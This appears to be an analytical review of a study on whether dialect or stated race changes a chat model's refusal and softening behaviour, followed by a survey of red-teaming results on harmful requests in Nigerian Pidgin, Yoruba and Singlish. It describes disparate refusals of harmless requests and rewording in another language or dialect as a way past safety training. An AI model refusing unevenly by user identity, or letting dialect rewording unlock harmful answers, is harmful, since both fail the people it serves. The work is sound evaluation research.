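| Race as a topic | Race compared with gender, for stated White users | 4.41 (1.52–12.74) |
| Implicit | Plain SAE control compared with stated White, on gender | 0.02 (0.01–0.04) |
| Black × implicit | Additional factor for AAE | 0.23 (0.13–0.39) |
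| Singaporean × implicit | Additional factor for Singlish | 0.02 (0.01–0.04) |
| Politics × implicit | Additional factor for politics without a stated identity | 0.09 (0.03–0.29) |
| Religion × implicit | Additional factor for religion without a stated identity | 0.03 (0.01–0.13) |
| Race as a topic × implicit | Additional factor for race without a stated identity | 0.69 (0.21–2.33) |

The odds ratio between two conditions is the product of the terms that differ between them. AAE differs from the plain SAE control by the "Black" and "Black × implicit" terms, so on gender openings its odds of refusal were about 1.8 times the control's (8.01 × 0.23). For Singlish, the odds were about a fiftieth of the control's (1.12 × 0.02).

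These ratios are much more extreme than those in the raw counts. Gemma refused stated Black users 637 times and completed 1,564 openings for them, against 455 refusals and 1,746 completions for stated White users, so the raw odds of refusal were only 1.56 times as high for stated Black users. The regression gives larger ratios because it compares conditions within a single opening, and differences between openings account for about 97% of the variation on the log-odds scale. Gemma would refuse or complete many openings whatever the condition, and those openings dilute the effect of race in the overall counts.

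The same difference explains the 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal that the paper reports for the implicit conditions. That figure comes from a simpler regression that has no interactions but still adjusts for each opening. Without that adjustment, the fall is 88%. The paper also reports a "400% increase" in the odds for users who stated they were Black, but the odds ratio in the simpler regression is 4.19, which is an increase of 319%.

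Average marginal effects are easier to interpret because they convert the results back into percentage points. Compared with stating that the user was White, stating that he was Black raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 points, and stating that he was Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. Compared with the plain SAE control, the probability of refusal was 0.6 points higher for AAE and 3.5 points lower for Singlish.

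### Refusals by topic

When the prompt stated an identity, Gemma refused openings about politics 8.2 points more often than openings about gender, and openings about religion 4.8 points more often. In the implicit conditions, the difference for politics fell to roughly zero, and Gemma refused openings about religion 1.5 points less often than those about gender. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect weakens both the model's reaction to identity and its ability to flag sensitive topics.

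The openings about race don't fit this conclusion. In the implicit conditions, their odds are about three times those for gender (4.41 × 0.69), and the additional factor of 0.69 is not statistically significant. The regression also can't show whether dialect changed the effect of topic, because it applies the same topic adjustment to all three implicit conditions. A change caused by removing the biography would look the same as one caused by AAE or Singlish.

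### Differences in similarity

The similarity analysis covers 24,669 replies, all those from both models except Gemma's refusals. Compared with replies to stated White users, replies to stated Black users scored 0.0084 lower and replies to stated Singaporean users scored 0.0097 lower. Compared with the plain SAE control, AAE scored 0.003 lower and Singlish 0.007 higher. All four differences are small but statistically significant. Qwen's replies scored nearly 0.02 higher than Gemma's, so the choice of model made a larger difference than stated identity or dialect.

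Only the Singlish cues brought replies closer to Wikipedia than SAE prompts did, although the paper's abstract states this of dialect cues in general. In their discussion of the results, Haq and Saldías themselves describe the AAE scores as similar to the control's.

Politeness could explain part of the lower scores for stated identities. In the examples the paper prints, Gemma sometimes followed its completion with an offer of further help when the user was Black or Singaporean. Precision averages over every token in the reply, so a sentence such as "Let me know if you need anything else!" would lower the score even if the completion were just as good, because the Wikipedia text has no counterpart to it.

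Leaving out refusals also makes the comparison uneven, because for Gemma it removes 29% of the openings for stated Black users but less than 1% of those for Singlish. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that this filtered out the most controversial openings, which could have affected the scores in either direction.

### Less softened content

Replies tended to be slightly less negative than Wikipedia, and stated identity made a small difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regard gap was 0.005 lower for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were White, and 0.008 lower for users who said they were Singaporean. Haq and Saldías interpret this as sanitization, an overcorrection in which the model gives more guarded replies after a minority label. However, the interval for the stated Black term in the regression table includes zero.

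For dialect, the differences were in the other direction, with replies more negative than in the plain SAE control by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish. The paper nevertheless reports that Singlish performed best of the three groups on all three measures, which is correct only if more negative text counts as better.

Topic had larger effects. With a stated identity, the gap was 0.066 lower for politics than for gender, and 0.078 lower for religion than for gender. In the implicit conditions, the models still softened their responses on politics and religion more than on gender, but these differences shrank to 0.039 and 0.053.

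There is some evidence that dialect contributed to this shift. Haq and Saldías also fitted a larger regression that let the effect of topic differ between plain SAE, AAE and Singlish. In the plain SAE control, replies on politics and religion became more negative by about 0.01 relative to gender. AAE and Singlish each added another 0.02 to 0.03. Only one of these four additions, for AAE on religion, was statistically significant, so the size of dialect's contribution is uncertain.

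### Examples of the replies

Haq and Saldías illustrate the change in tone with an opening about Jesse Jackson Jr., who resigned from Congress during an investigation into his campaign funds. They describe the replies to stated Black and Singaporean users as vague and the replies to dialect prompts as blunter and more precise. They quote the phrases "before being convicted of corruption charges in 2013" and "served time in prison" as evidence.

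The full replies in the paper's appendix do not support this contrast. The phrase about the conviction comes from Qwen's reply to the plain SAE control. "Served time in prison" appears in both Gemma's reply to the AAE prompt and its nearly identical reply to the stated White user. Gemma's reply to the Singlish prompt describes Jackson as the son of a civil rights leader and gives the years he served, but does not mention any crime.

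Another opening was about anarchism in Algeria. For the stated White user, Gemma mentioned a blend of anarchist and indigenous revolutionary thought. For the stated Singaporean user, it mentioned Berber and Arab communities, much as it did in the plain SAE control. For the stated Black user, it also offered to elaborate and wished him luck in his job. Haq and Saldías call this the "Chaperone Effect", in which a perceived identity leads the model to perform helpfulness instead of simply giving the facts. The reply shows that Gemma used the biography, but a few printed examples can't establish how common the effect is.

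### The authors' interpretation

Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react to surface features, especially explicit identity labels. They argue that a phrase like "I am Black" makes the model respond more cautiously, while AAE and Singlish do not, because safety training has not taught it to associate those dialects with the same identities. They did not examine the model's internals, so this mechanism remains a hypothesis. They also suggest a deeper cause in the pretraining data. Automated quality and toxicity filters remove or misrepresent much dialect writing, which would leave safety training to rely mostly on keywords.

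They call it a paradox that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. Because Qwen refused nothing, they attribute the effect to particular ways of training models rather than to language models in general.

Few people begin a request by stating their race, but Haq and Saldías argue that the result still matters because some chatbots store facts about their users. If a chatbot stores a user's race and adds it to the system prompt, the user could face more refusals in every later conversation without mentioning race again. Poole-Dayan and colleagues raised a similar concern about ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024.

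The paper describes a trade-off for dialect speakers, who get fewer refusals and more direct answers but also see more negative material about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías ask whether this is better access or weaker protection, and they present it as a conflict of values that their data can't settle. On one view, softening answers is gatekeeping that protects companies from liability, and dialect speakers are getting the information everyone should have. On the other, the lack of moderation is a kind of negligence that exposes already marginalized people to more hostile content than other users see. The paper also asks whether engineers should control the degree of softening through a system prompt that users never see, or users should control it through a visible setting.

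## What the comparison of stated race and dialect can show

Haq and Saldías mainly compared dialect prompts with prompts that stated an identity. Comparing both with their plain SAE control is more informative, because the control contains neither a biography nor dialect. The differences in Gemma's refusal counts between conditions give the effect of each change to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Change in refusals (out of 2,201) | Percentage points |
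|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE → White biography | +355 | +16.1 |
| Plain SAE → Singaporean biography | +314 | +14.3 |
| White biography → Black biography | +182 | +8.3 |
| Plain SAE → AAE | +19 | +0.9 |
| Plain SAE → Singlish | −82 | −3.7 |

There were 518 fewer refusals (23.5 points) with AAE than with the Black biography. Changing "Black" to "White" accounts for 182 of these and removing the biography for another 355. Writing the instruction in AAE then adds 19 refusals back, so by this breakdown AAE contributed nothing to the drop. There were 396 fewer refusals with Singlish than with the Singaporean biography. Removing the biography accounts for 314 of these (79%) and Singlish for the other 82.

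### Dialect compared with the plain control

The 0.9-point rise for AAE may be due to chance. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the rise is 1.3 times its standard error, below the conventional significance threshold of about 1.96. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 2.1 points.

The samples weren't really separate, because Gemma received the same openings in both conditions. A paired test looks only at openings whose outcome changed. If Gemma refused *b* openings only in AAE and *c* openings only in plain SAE, then *b* − *c* = 19 and

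z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Haq and Saldías don't report how many openings changed, so it's unclear whether the rise in refusals is significant. It is if fewer than 94 changed. The number could be anywhere from 19, if the two sets of refusals overlapped as much as possible (z = 4.4), to 219, if they didn't overlap at all (z = 1.3). Even a significant rise would not be evidence of a jailbreak, which would lower refusals.

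For Singlish, Gemma refused 18 openings instead of 100. This fall is not due to chance, since z is at least 7.5 on either test. It is the study's best evidence that a dialect instruction can reduce refusals, although it comes from one wording and one model.

### The missing conditions

An experiment that added an occupation-only biography and paired every biography with every dialect would have 15 conditions. Haq and Saldías tested six of them.

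| Biography | SAE | AAE | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Occupation only | missing | missing | missing |
| Occupation and "White" | 20.7% | missing | missing |
| Occupation and "Black" | 28.9% | missing | missing |
| Occupation and "Singaporean" | 18.8% | missing | missing |

No prompt combined a biography with dialect, so the study could not test whether dialect undoes a refusal that a stated identity triggers. The results are consistent with AAE canceling the effect of "I'm Black", in which case Gemma would refuse about 5% of prompts that combine the two. They are also consistent with AAE having no effect when the prompt includes the biography, in which case Gemma would refuse about 29%.

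Haq and Saldías write that dialect "effectively neutralized this penalty" and support this with a regression coefficient of −4.17. But that coefficient compares the White biography with the plain control, and neither prompt contains dialect.

They also cite the interaction between "Black" and "implicit" as evidence that AAE removes the "Black Penalty". This interaction compares the gap between the Black and White biographies with the gap between AAE and plain SAE. The second gap would be small if AAE cancelled a penalty, but it would also be small if Gemma had not treated AAE as a sign of race.

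The other missing condition is a biography that doesn't mention race. The White biography added a race, a sex, an occupation and a request for help to the plain instruction, and any of these could have caused some of the 16.1-point rise. According to the paper, gender and occupation were constant across all conditions, but the control and dialect prompts mention neither. So it is unclear whether Gemma reacts to race labels in general or to any user who introduces himself.

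Evidence from an older Gemma model leaves the same question open. On the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused almost only when it was given a persona, but every persona that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested named a gender, race, religion or disability status, so they had no neutral persona for comparison.

A neutral version is fairly easy to make. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used matched conversations in which the assistant's turns stayed the same, but some versions had cues to the user's identity and others had neutral filler in their place. Such a comparison separates the effect of an identity cue from the effect of added text.

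### Where the biography appeared

Haq and Saldías warn about chatbots that store a user's race, a warning that depends on the biographies having been in the system prompt. In their table of prompts, however, the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant" and the biography is in the same template as the request.

The results are better evidence about users who state their race than about users whose race a chatbot has stored. This difference may not have mattered for Gemma, because Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* says developers should put system-level instructions in the first user message.

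### Differences in wording

The plain control is also an imperfect comparison for dialect because it lacks the phrase "I need help with this", a version of which appears in both dialect instructions and all three biographies. If that phrase makes Gemma refuse more often, the control's refusal rate is too low for a fair comparison. For example, if an SAE instruction with the phrase had a refusal rate of 8%, the 5.4% for AAE would be a reduction. If the phrase makes Gemma refuse less often, AAE raised refusals by more than 0.9 points. The study therefore doesn't establish that AAE has no effect.

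The dialect prompts are also more informal than the control. The AAE instruction begins with "Yo" and the Singlish one with "Eh", while the control has no greeting. The AAE template also contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". If Gemma received it in that form, the AAE condition also tested the effect of a typing error.

The Singlish template doesn't match the paper's description of it. It uses "leh" instead of "lah", keeps "I", and uses "one" only as a number. The large fall in refusals for Singlish could come from any of these features, or from the word "answer", where the other instructions use "response".

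### Safety refusals and requests for missing text

Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, all but 38 were soft refusals, such as requests for the full prompt. Of the 38 hard refusals, 28 were to prompts with a stated identity and 10 to prompts without one.

| Condition | Soft refusals | Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black biography | 630 | 7 |
| White biography | 440 | 15 |
| Singaporean biography | 408 | 6 |
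| AAE | 116 | 3 |
| Plain SAE | 95 | 5 |
| Singlish | 16 | 2 |

Hard refusals were more common with a biography (0.42% of prompts) than without one (0.15%). But there were too few to draw conclusions about dialect, since AAE and the plain control differ by only two refusals. Haq and Saldías attribute the 15 hard refusals for White users to rigid filters around the names of majority groups. If "White" and "Black" were equally likely to trigger hard refusals, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

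The soft refusals may have been reactions to incomplete text, unrelated to safety. Dhamala and colleagues made most of the openings by keeping only the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence plus the name of a person, belief or ideology. They used them to test models such as GPT-2, which continue whatever text they receive. A chat model treats its input as a message to answer, and Gemma was asked for a "response to this prompt" and was not told that the text was an unfinished sentence to complete. One opening was "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and someone who received that as a message might reasonably ask for the rest.

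Researchers who classify refusals usually separate the two cases. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) distinguished refusals in which the model can't do the task from those in which it shouldn't. They put "missing context" in the first group, with the example of a user who asks for help with a program error but doesn't provide the code. A response that asks for the full prompt belongs in the same category. Von Recum and colleagues recognized that a single refusal can have both kinds of reason.

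Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, recorded whether a model did the task separately from the reason it gave for not doing it. The reasons were a lack of ability or information, the model's rules, and ethics, and some replies gave none. Under this scheme, Gemma's requests for the full prompt would count as failures to do the task, as Haq and Saldías say, but most would probably fall under missing information rather than rules or ethics. When Li, Wang and colleagues gave 16 models harmful requests, most mainly gave ethical reasons for refusing.

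Haq and Saldías argue that the reason makes no difference to the user, who has been denied a service and has to do extra work to get it. This is partly persuasive as an argument about quality of service, because if stated Black users have to explain themselves more often than stated White users, that is unfair whatever the cause. But a user can answer a request for clarification with one more message. The experiment ended after Gemma's first reply, so it did not measure how often Gemma would have finished the sentence if the user had replied that the fragment was the whole prompt.

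It is much weaker as an argument about jailbreaks. If a Singlish instruction leads Gemma to finish a fragment instead of asking for the rest, the user has not bypassed a safety rule.

### Identical openings in different prompts

Haq and Saldías anticipate the objection that the openings were ambiguous. They reply that all six conditions used the same openings, so a real need for more context would have affected all six similarly. They also cite the 706 openings with mixed outcomes as evidence that stated race is the most likely trigger.

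The prompts used identical openings with different instructions around them. Gemma refused 455 openings with the White biography and 100 with the plain control, so at least 355 openings, half of the 706, changed from completion to refusal between those two prompts. Neither prompt contains dialect or names a minority. Something in the instructions clearly affected refusals, but the mixed outcomes alone can't show that it was race.

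The biography may have made the prompt seem incomplete. A man who gives his occupation and says he needs help with "this" seems to have a particular task in mind, and a fragment about anarchism doesn't explain what the task is. Gemma may therefore have been more likely to respond with a request for details than when the prompt contained only an instruction and a fragment. This explanation is untested, but it would produce the same concentration of soft refusals in the biography conditions.

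Some mixed outcomes may also be due to chance. Chat models usually choose words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a completion one time and a refusal the next. Gemma gave only one reply to each opening in each condition. If its replies were random in this way, some openings would have had mixed outcomes even if all six prompts had been identical.

The authors' reply works better for the comparison between Black and White users, because those two prompts differ by a single word. The difference of 182 refusals is highly significant however much the two sets of refusals overlapped (z is at least 6.8 on a paired test). With this wording, calling the user "Black" instead of "White" made Gemma ask for clarification more often. But it asked "Singaporean" users less often than "White" ones, so the result doesn't support the idea of a general penalty for stating a minority or non-Western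 identity.

### Two odds ratios from the same data

The paper reports that the odds of refusal were 99.88% lower without a biography, an odds ratio of 0.0012, but the raw counts give a ratio of about 0.13. With a biography, Gemma refused 1,506 prompts and completed 5,097, so the odds of refusal were 0.295. Without one, it refused 237 and completed 6,366, so the odds were 0.037.

Both figures are correct. The raw ratio is a marginal odds ratio, which compares the odds across all openings together. The regression gives a conditional odds ratio, which compares the odds for the same opening.

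The same data can produce both. For example, suppose that removing the biography multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.0012 for each of 1,000 openings, but the openings start from very different odds.

| Type of opening | Number | Odds of refusal with a biography | Refusals with a biography | Refusals without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always completed | 741 | 1 to 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually refused | 220 | 10 to 1 | 200 | 3 |
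| Almost always refused | 39 | 10,000 to 1 | 39 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 239 | 39 |

For the 39 openings in the third row, the odds fall from 10,000 to 12, but odds of 12 still mean a 92% chance of refusal. The 741 openings in the first row were almost never refused to begin with. Only the 220 in the second row have a refusal rate that changes much. Across all 1,000 openings, the odds fall from 239/761 to 39/961, so the marginal odds ratio is 0.13, close to that in the real data, even though the conditional odds ratio is 0.0012.

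This also happens in a perfectly randomized experiment, so it is not a sign of bias. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an example in which a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10 but the marginal odds ratio is about 1.6. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining medical trials, explains that the marginal ratio moves closer to 1 as people's starting risks vary more. The odds of refusal varied extremely widely across Gemma's openings. In the regression behind the 99.88% figure, an opening one standard deviation above the average had about 7,000 times the average odds.

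Percentage points don't have this problem, as Daniel and colleagues explain, because the average change across openings equals the change in the overall rate. Without a biography, Gemma's refusal rate fell 19.2 points, from 22.8% to 3.6%. This drop is easier to interpret than either odds ratio, but it still isn't an effect of dialect, because a third of the prompts without a biography were plain SAE.

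The paper's "400% increase" for users who said they were Black comes from an odds ratio of 4.19, which is also conditional. In the raw counts, their refusal rate was 40% higher than the rate for users who said they were White.

The 4.19 isn't purely an effect of stated race either, because it combines the difference between the Black and White biographies with the difference between AAE and plain SAE. It comes from a regression without interactions, which assumes that the "Black" term has the same effect with and without a biography.

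### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would include all the missing conditions. It would present every request with no biography, with a biography that gives only an occupation, and with otherwise identical biographies that add a race. Each version would be paired with an instruction in SAE, in AAE, and in Singlish.

| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
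| Occupation-only biography vs. none, both in SAE | Does any self-introduction raise refusals? |
| Biography with race vs. occupation only, both in SAE | Does naming a race raise them further? |
| Black biography in AAE vs. in SAE | Does AAE undo refusals that stated race triggers? |
| AAE vs. SAE, both without a biography | Does AAE change refusals by itself? |

The third comparison is decisive for Haq and Saldías's claim. If AAE removes the effect of stated race, refusals for the Black biography should fall from about 29% to about 5% when the instruction changes to AAE. If they stay near 29%, the fall in the original study came from removing the biography.

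The instructions would have to differ only in the feature under test. If one says "I need help with this", all of them should, in their own dialect. They should also say clearly that the text is the beginning of a sentence for the model to finish. It would then be much harder to defend a model's request for the full prompt as reasonable. An informal SAE version would help separate dialect from casual style, and several phrasings of each instruction would show whether a result depends on one particle or one typing error.

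Native speakers should write the dialect versions. Researchers could keep some of the control that inserted markers provide by giving the writers a fixed list of points to include, using several writers for each variety, and having other speakers check that the meaning is the same.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared dialect with names, past conversations and stated race. A language model translated the prompts into AAE, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. The study measured how each cue changed three models' answers to questions about health, salaries and law, relative to prompts with no cue. The changes depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. On average, the changes caused by AAE correlated only moderately with those caused by other cues for Black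 users (about 0.49), while the correlation between Black and White users for the same cue was about 0.98.

Those results concern advice rather than refusals, but they are a reason not to treat AAE as an implicit way of saying "I'm Black". Tonneau and colleagues also tested descriptions that gave only race or only gender, and presented them as entries in the chatbot's memory. That format would test the concern about stored identities more directly than a biography typed into the request.

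The experiment needs both harmless and harmful requests, and researchers would also have to judge whether the answers to the harmful ones were actually harmful. They should record whether the model did the task in each reply and, if it didn't, what reason it gave. Li, Wang and colleagues showed that this is practical. Two people agreed on both labels for all 100 replies they checked, and an automated judge matched the human labels for 95 of 100 replies on whether the model did the task and for 72 of 77 on the reason it gave.

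Several models are necessary because only Gemma refused anything in the original study. They should include models that sometimes refuse, since a model that never refuses can't be used to test whether dialect reduces refusals. Six of the 16 models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested refused nothing or almost nothing on the offensiveness task, with or without a persona.

The experiment would also need enough requests to detect small effects. If AAE raises the true refusal rate from 4.5% to 5.4%, researchers would need about 10,000 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with the conditions treated as separate samples. A paired analysis could need far fewer if most requests have the same outcome in both conditions. Researchers should therefore report how many requests changed from completion to refusal and how many changed the other way. They should also repeat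 each prompt to measure how often the outcome changes by chance.

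## Tests of harmful requests written in dialect

Researchers have tested whether models answer harmful requests written in Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and a few other varieties. Haq and Saldías gave their models only harmless sentences to complete, so they didn't test this.

If dialect weakens a model's safety, the model should understand the dialect request, refuse it less often than the same request in standard English, and give more harmful answers.

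### The design of the Nigerian Pidgin study

Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based creole that grew out of contact between English and Nigerian languages, and tens of millions of people use it every day. Linguists usually treat it as a separate language, but it shares so much vocabulary with English that it is the closest well-tested comparison for AAE and Singlish. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) compared Nigerian Pidgin with English and with Yoruba, a Nigerian language unrelated to English.

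The researchers started with 400 harmful requests in English, 100 for each of four types: hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 of these from existing collections, replacing generic references with ones to Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and politics, and wrote the other 228. The harmful purpose was explicit in every request.

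A native speaker translated all 400 into Pidgin from scratch. For Yoruba, a native-speaking linguist corrected drafts from Google Translate. The translators were told to keep the wording natural and not to soften anything. Translating this way avoids the artificial dialect that can result from inserting dialect markers. The English originals were already about Nigeria, so they are a good control because they differed from the Pidgin versions only in language.

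Six models received each request once, with no earlier conversation. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful, whether it engaged substantively with the request, and whether it showed that the model had understood. A third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the two annotators ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published rates come from a 30% sample of the replies, 120 for each model in each language.

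### Results in English and Pidgin

In the table below, comprehension is the share of replies that showed understanding. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusal, English | Refusal, Pidgin | Attack success, English | Attack success, Pidgin | Comprehension, English | Comprehension, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 67 | 13 | 12 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 37 | 18 | 23 | 50 | 55 |
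| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 36 | 16 | 31 | 74 | 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 27 | 13 | 28 | 99 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 8 | 34 | 46 | 82 | 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 | 4 | 60 | 48 | 68 | 52 |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically in the two languages, refusing 69% of the English requests and 67% of the Pidgin ones and understanding nearly all of both. Of the six models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced the results that most closely resembled a jailbreak. It refused 21% of the requests in English but only 8% in Pidgin, and its harmful answers rose from 34% to 46% even though it understood far fewer of the Pidgin requests.

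Each figure is based on 120 replies, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the English and Pidgin replies are treated as separate samples, refusals fell for all six models, but only the fall for Llama 3.1 8B is statistically significant. Harmful answers rose significantly for Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the rise for Llama 3.1 8B was just short of significant. Averaged over all six models, refusals fell from 36% to 30% and harmful answers rose from 26% to 31%.

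Llama 3.3 70B shows why refusal rates are a poor substitute for attack success rates. It refused 38% of requests in English and 36% in Pidgin, but its share of harmful answers nearly doubled in Pidgin. When it did not refuse, 26% of its replies were harmful in English and 48% in Pidgin.

Qwen3 32B showed a similar pattern. It engaged with 34% of the requests in English and 69% in Pidgin, but its open refusals fell only 7 points, from 34% to 27%, so counting open refusals alone would miss most of the change. About a third of its English replies neither engaged nor openly refused, and some of these were probably soft refusals.

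However, the engagement judgments are rough. Gemini's refusal and engagement rates in English add up to 117%, so the annotators must have counted some replies as both, although their guidelines ruled this out.

Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that safety training centered on English does not transfer to Nigerian languages. For Pidgin, this holds for some models but clearly not for Gemini.

### When failure to understand looks like safety

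The Yoruba results show how misleading a low attack success rate can be.

| Model | Refusal, Yoruba | Attack success, Yoruba | Comprehension, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Aya 101 | 0 | 25 | 28 |

Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the requests in Yoruba. It gave harmful answers to 1%, the lowest attack success rate of any model and language combination in the study, but it also refused only 1%. Most of its replies had little to do with the request, so they were neither safe nor dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the Yoruba prompt over and over, and Aya 101 sometimes repeated a greeting.

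Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and refused more than half of them, so its low rate of 6% reflects refusals rather than a failure to understand.

GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of a real safety failure. It evidently understood most of the Yoruba requests, yet its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%.

Aya 101, an open model from Cohere trained on 101 languages, refused almost nothing in any language, so its results can be used to estimate how much poor comprehension lowers the attack success rate. That rate was 60% in English, 48% in Pidgin and 25% in Yoruba. Dividing each figure by the model's comprehension rate in that language gives 88%, 92% and 89%. If Aya gave harmful answers only to requests it understood, it was about equally likely to answer those requests harmfully in all three languages. A later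 version that understood Yoruba better could therefore give harmful answers in Yoruba much more often, even if it were no more likely to answer harmfully when it understood a request.

A model can give a harmful reply without showing that it understood the request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%, so this happened in at least 3% of its replies, possibly because a model that repeats a hateful request produces hateful text.

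The comprehension scores also have a flaw. GPT-4o mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba, but it is very unlikely to understand Yoruba better than English. Its English refusal and comprehension rates add up to almost exactly 100%, so the annotators may have marked its short stock refusals as showing no understanding. If so, the score underestimates comprehension whenever a model refuses briefly.

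Other tests also show that models can seem safe because they misunderstand harmful requests. In *TukaBench*, GPT-3.5 refused 56% of harmful prompts in English but only 18% in African languages. Attacks still succeeded about as often (40% in English and 38% in African languages) because off-target replies rose from 4% to 44%. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that when the small model Qwen-2.5-3B took no action on harmful requests in Haitian Creole, a French-based creole, only 20% of its replies were refusals and 73% were misunderstandings or deflections.

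### Singlish and hateful content

The largest published comparison of English and Singlish concerns hate speech. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) built SGToxicGuard, a test for the languages of Singapore, and ran it on six models, including two adapted for Southeast Asia, SEA-LION and SeaLLM. The test has three tasks, and the paper doesn't report a refusal rate for any of them.

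- In the conversation task, one speaker makes a hateful statement and the model writes the other speaker's reply. The score is the share of replies that are hateful. A model can do well by objecting politely, so refusing isn't necessary.
- In the fill-in-the-blank task, the model completes a hateful sentence by choosing from a list of social groups or answering "I am not sure". The score is the share of replies that choose a group. Refusals and "I am not sure" both count as neutral.
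- In the tweet task, the model has to turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet. The score is the share of hateful tweets. A refusal and a harmless tweet count equally as success.

The table gives the results in percent for English and then Singlish.

| Model | Hateful replies in conversation | Biased choices | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v2 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 18 → 30 | 10 → 18 |
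| SeaLLM v3 7B | 2.9 → 8.8 | 33 → 38 | 9 → 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2 → 0.4 | 18 → 99 | 12 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 7 | 0.1 → 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 → 0.7 | 27 → 65 | 33 → 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 → 0.1 | 3 → 9 | 2 → 32 |

In the conversation task, Singlish made little difference to the rate of hateful replies, except for SeaLLM and Qwen. Hu and colleagues mark GPT-4o mini's rise from 0% to 0.09% as statistically significant, although that is about two replies out of 2,314. GPT-4o mini also judged which replies were hateful, and it misclassified 3.7% of the labelled Singlish statements they tested it on. That error rate is larger than most of the differences in this task.

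The tweet task produced much larger increases, from 7 points for SEA-LION to 50 for SeaLLM. These are far too large to be explained by errors by the judge, which agreed with people on 93% of 400 sampled cases. They show that the models produce hateful text more often in Singlish, possibly because they are less able to recognize it as hateful. The instruction was in English in both conditions, and only the hateful statement and the requested tweet were changed to Singlish, so the task doesn't test whether users can get past a refusal by making their request in Singlish.

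Hu and colleagues also repeated the tweet task with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. When only that number changed, Llama's share of hateful tweets in Singlish ranged from under 1% to 77%, and its English results varied similarly. A percentage from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how Llama would behave with another.

The fill-in-the-blank results are harder to interpret. Mistral chose an ethnic group in 99% of the Singlish questions, but ethnic groups were the first three options on the list, so it may have been choosing by position. The English and Singlish question sets also don't seem to be the same size. The paper lists 182 questions for each language, but the English percentages correspond to whole numbers of replies only if there were about 300.

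Still, this task comes closest to recording refusals, because the paper separately counts replies that chose none of the options, which include refusals. The share of such replies fell in Singlish for all six models. For Qwen it fell from 99% to 16%, but most of these replies were replaced by "I am not sure", so its biased choices rose by only 6 points. For Llama it fell from 69% to 14%, and its biased choices more than doubled.

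The English and Singlish statements were not exact translations either. The conversation and tweet tasks used 2,563 English statements and 2,314 Singlish ones, and some of the Singlish statements named local targets, such as foreign workers instead of immigrants. Part of the gap may come from these differences in content rather than from dialect. They seem unlikely to explain all of Qwen's rise in hateful tweets from 0.1% to 36%, but they make the smaller differences less certain.

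Adapting a model to the region did not reliably reduce hateful output. SeaLLM had the highest rates of hateful replies and hateful tweets in Singlish, while SEA-LION had the lowest rate of hateful tweets and tied for the lowest rate of hateful replies.

### Dialect compared with slang

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a broader but less specific test. It has 440 requests in 44 categories, which range from violent crime to unqualified legal advice. Each request also has 20 reworded versions, including one written in "uncommon dialects". The score is the share of requests for which the model provides substantial help. Some developers allow their models to answer requests in the milder categories, so providing help is not always a safety failure.

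| Model | Compliance with plain requests (%) | Change with dialect (points) | Change with slang (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +14 | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | +6 | +3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +3 | +5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +10 | +9 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | −4 | −4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −1 | −4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 0 | −11 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +12 | 0 |

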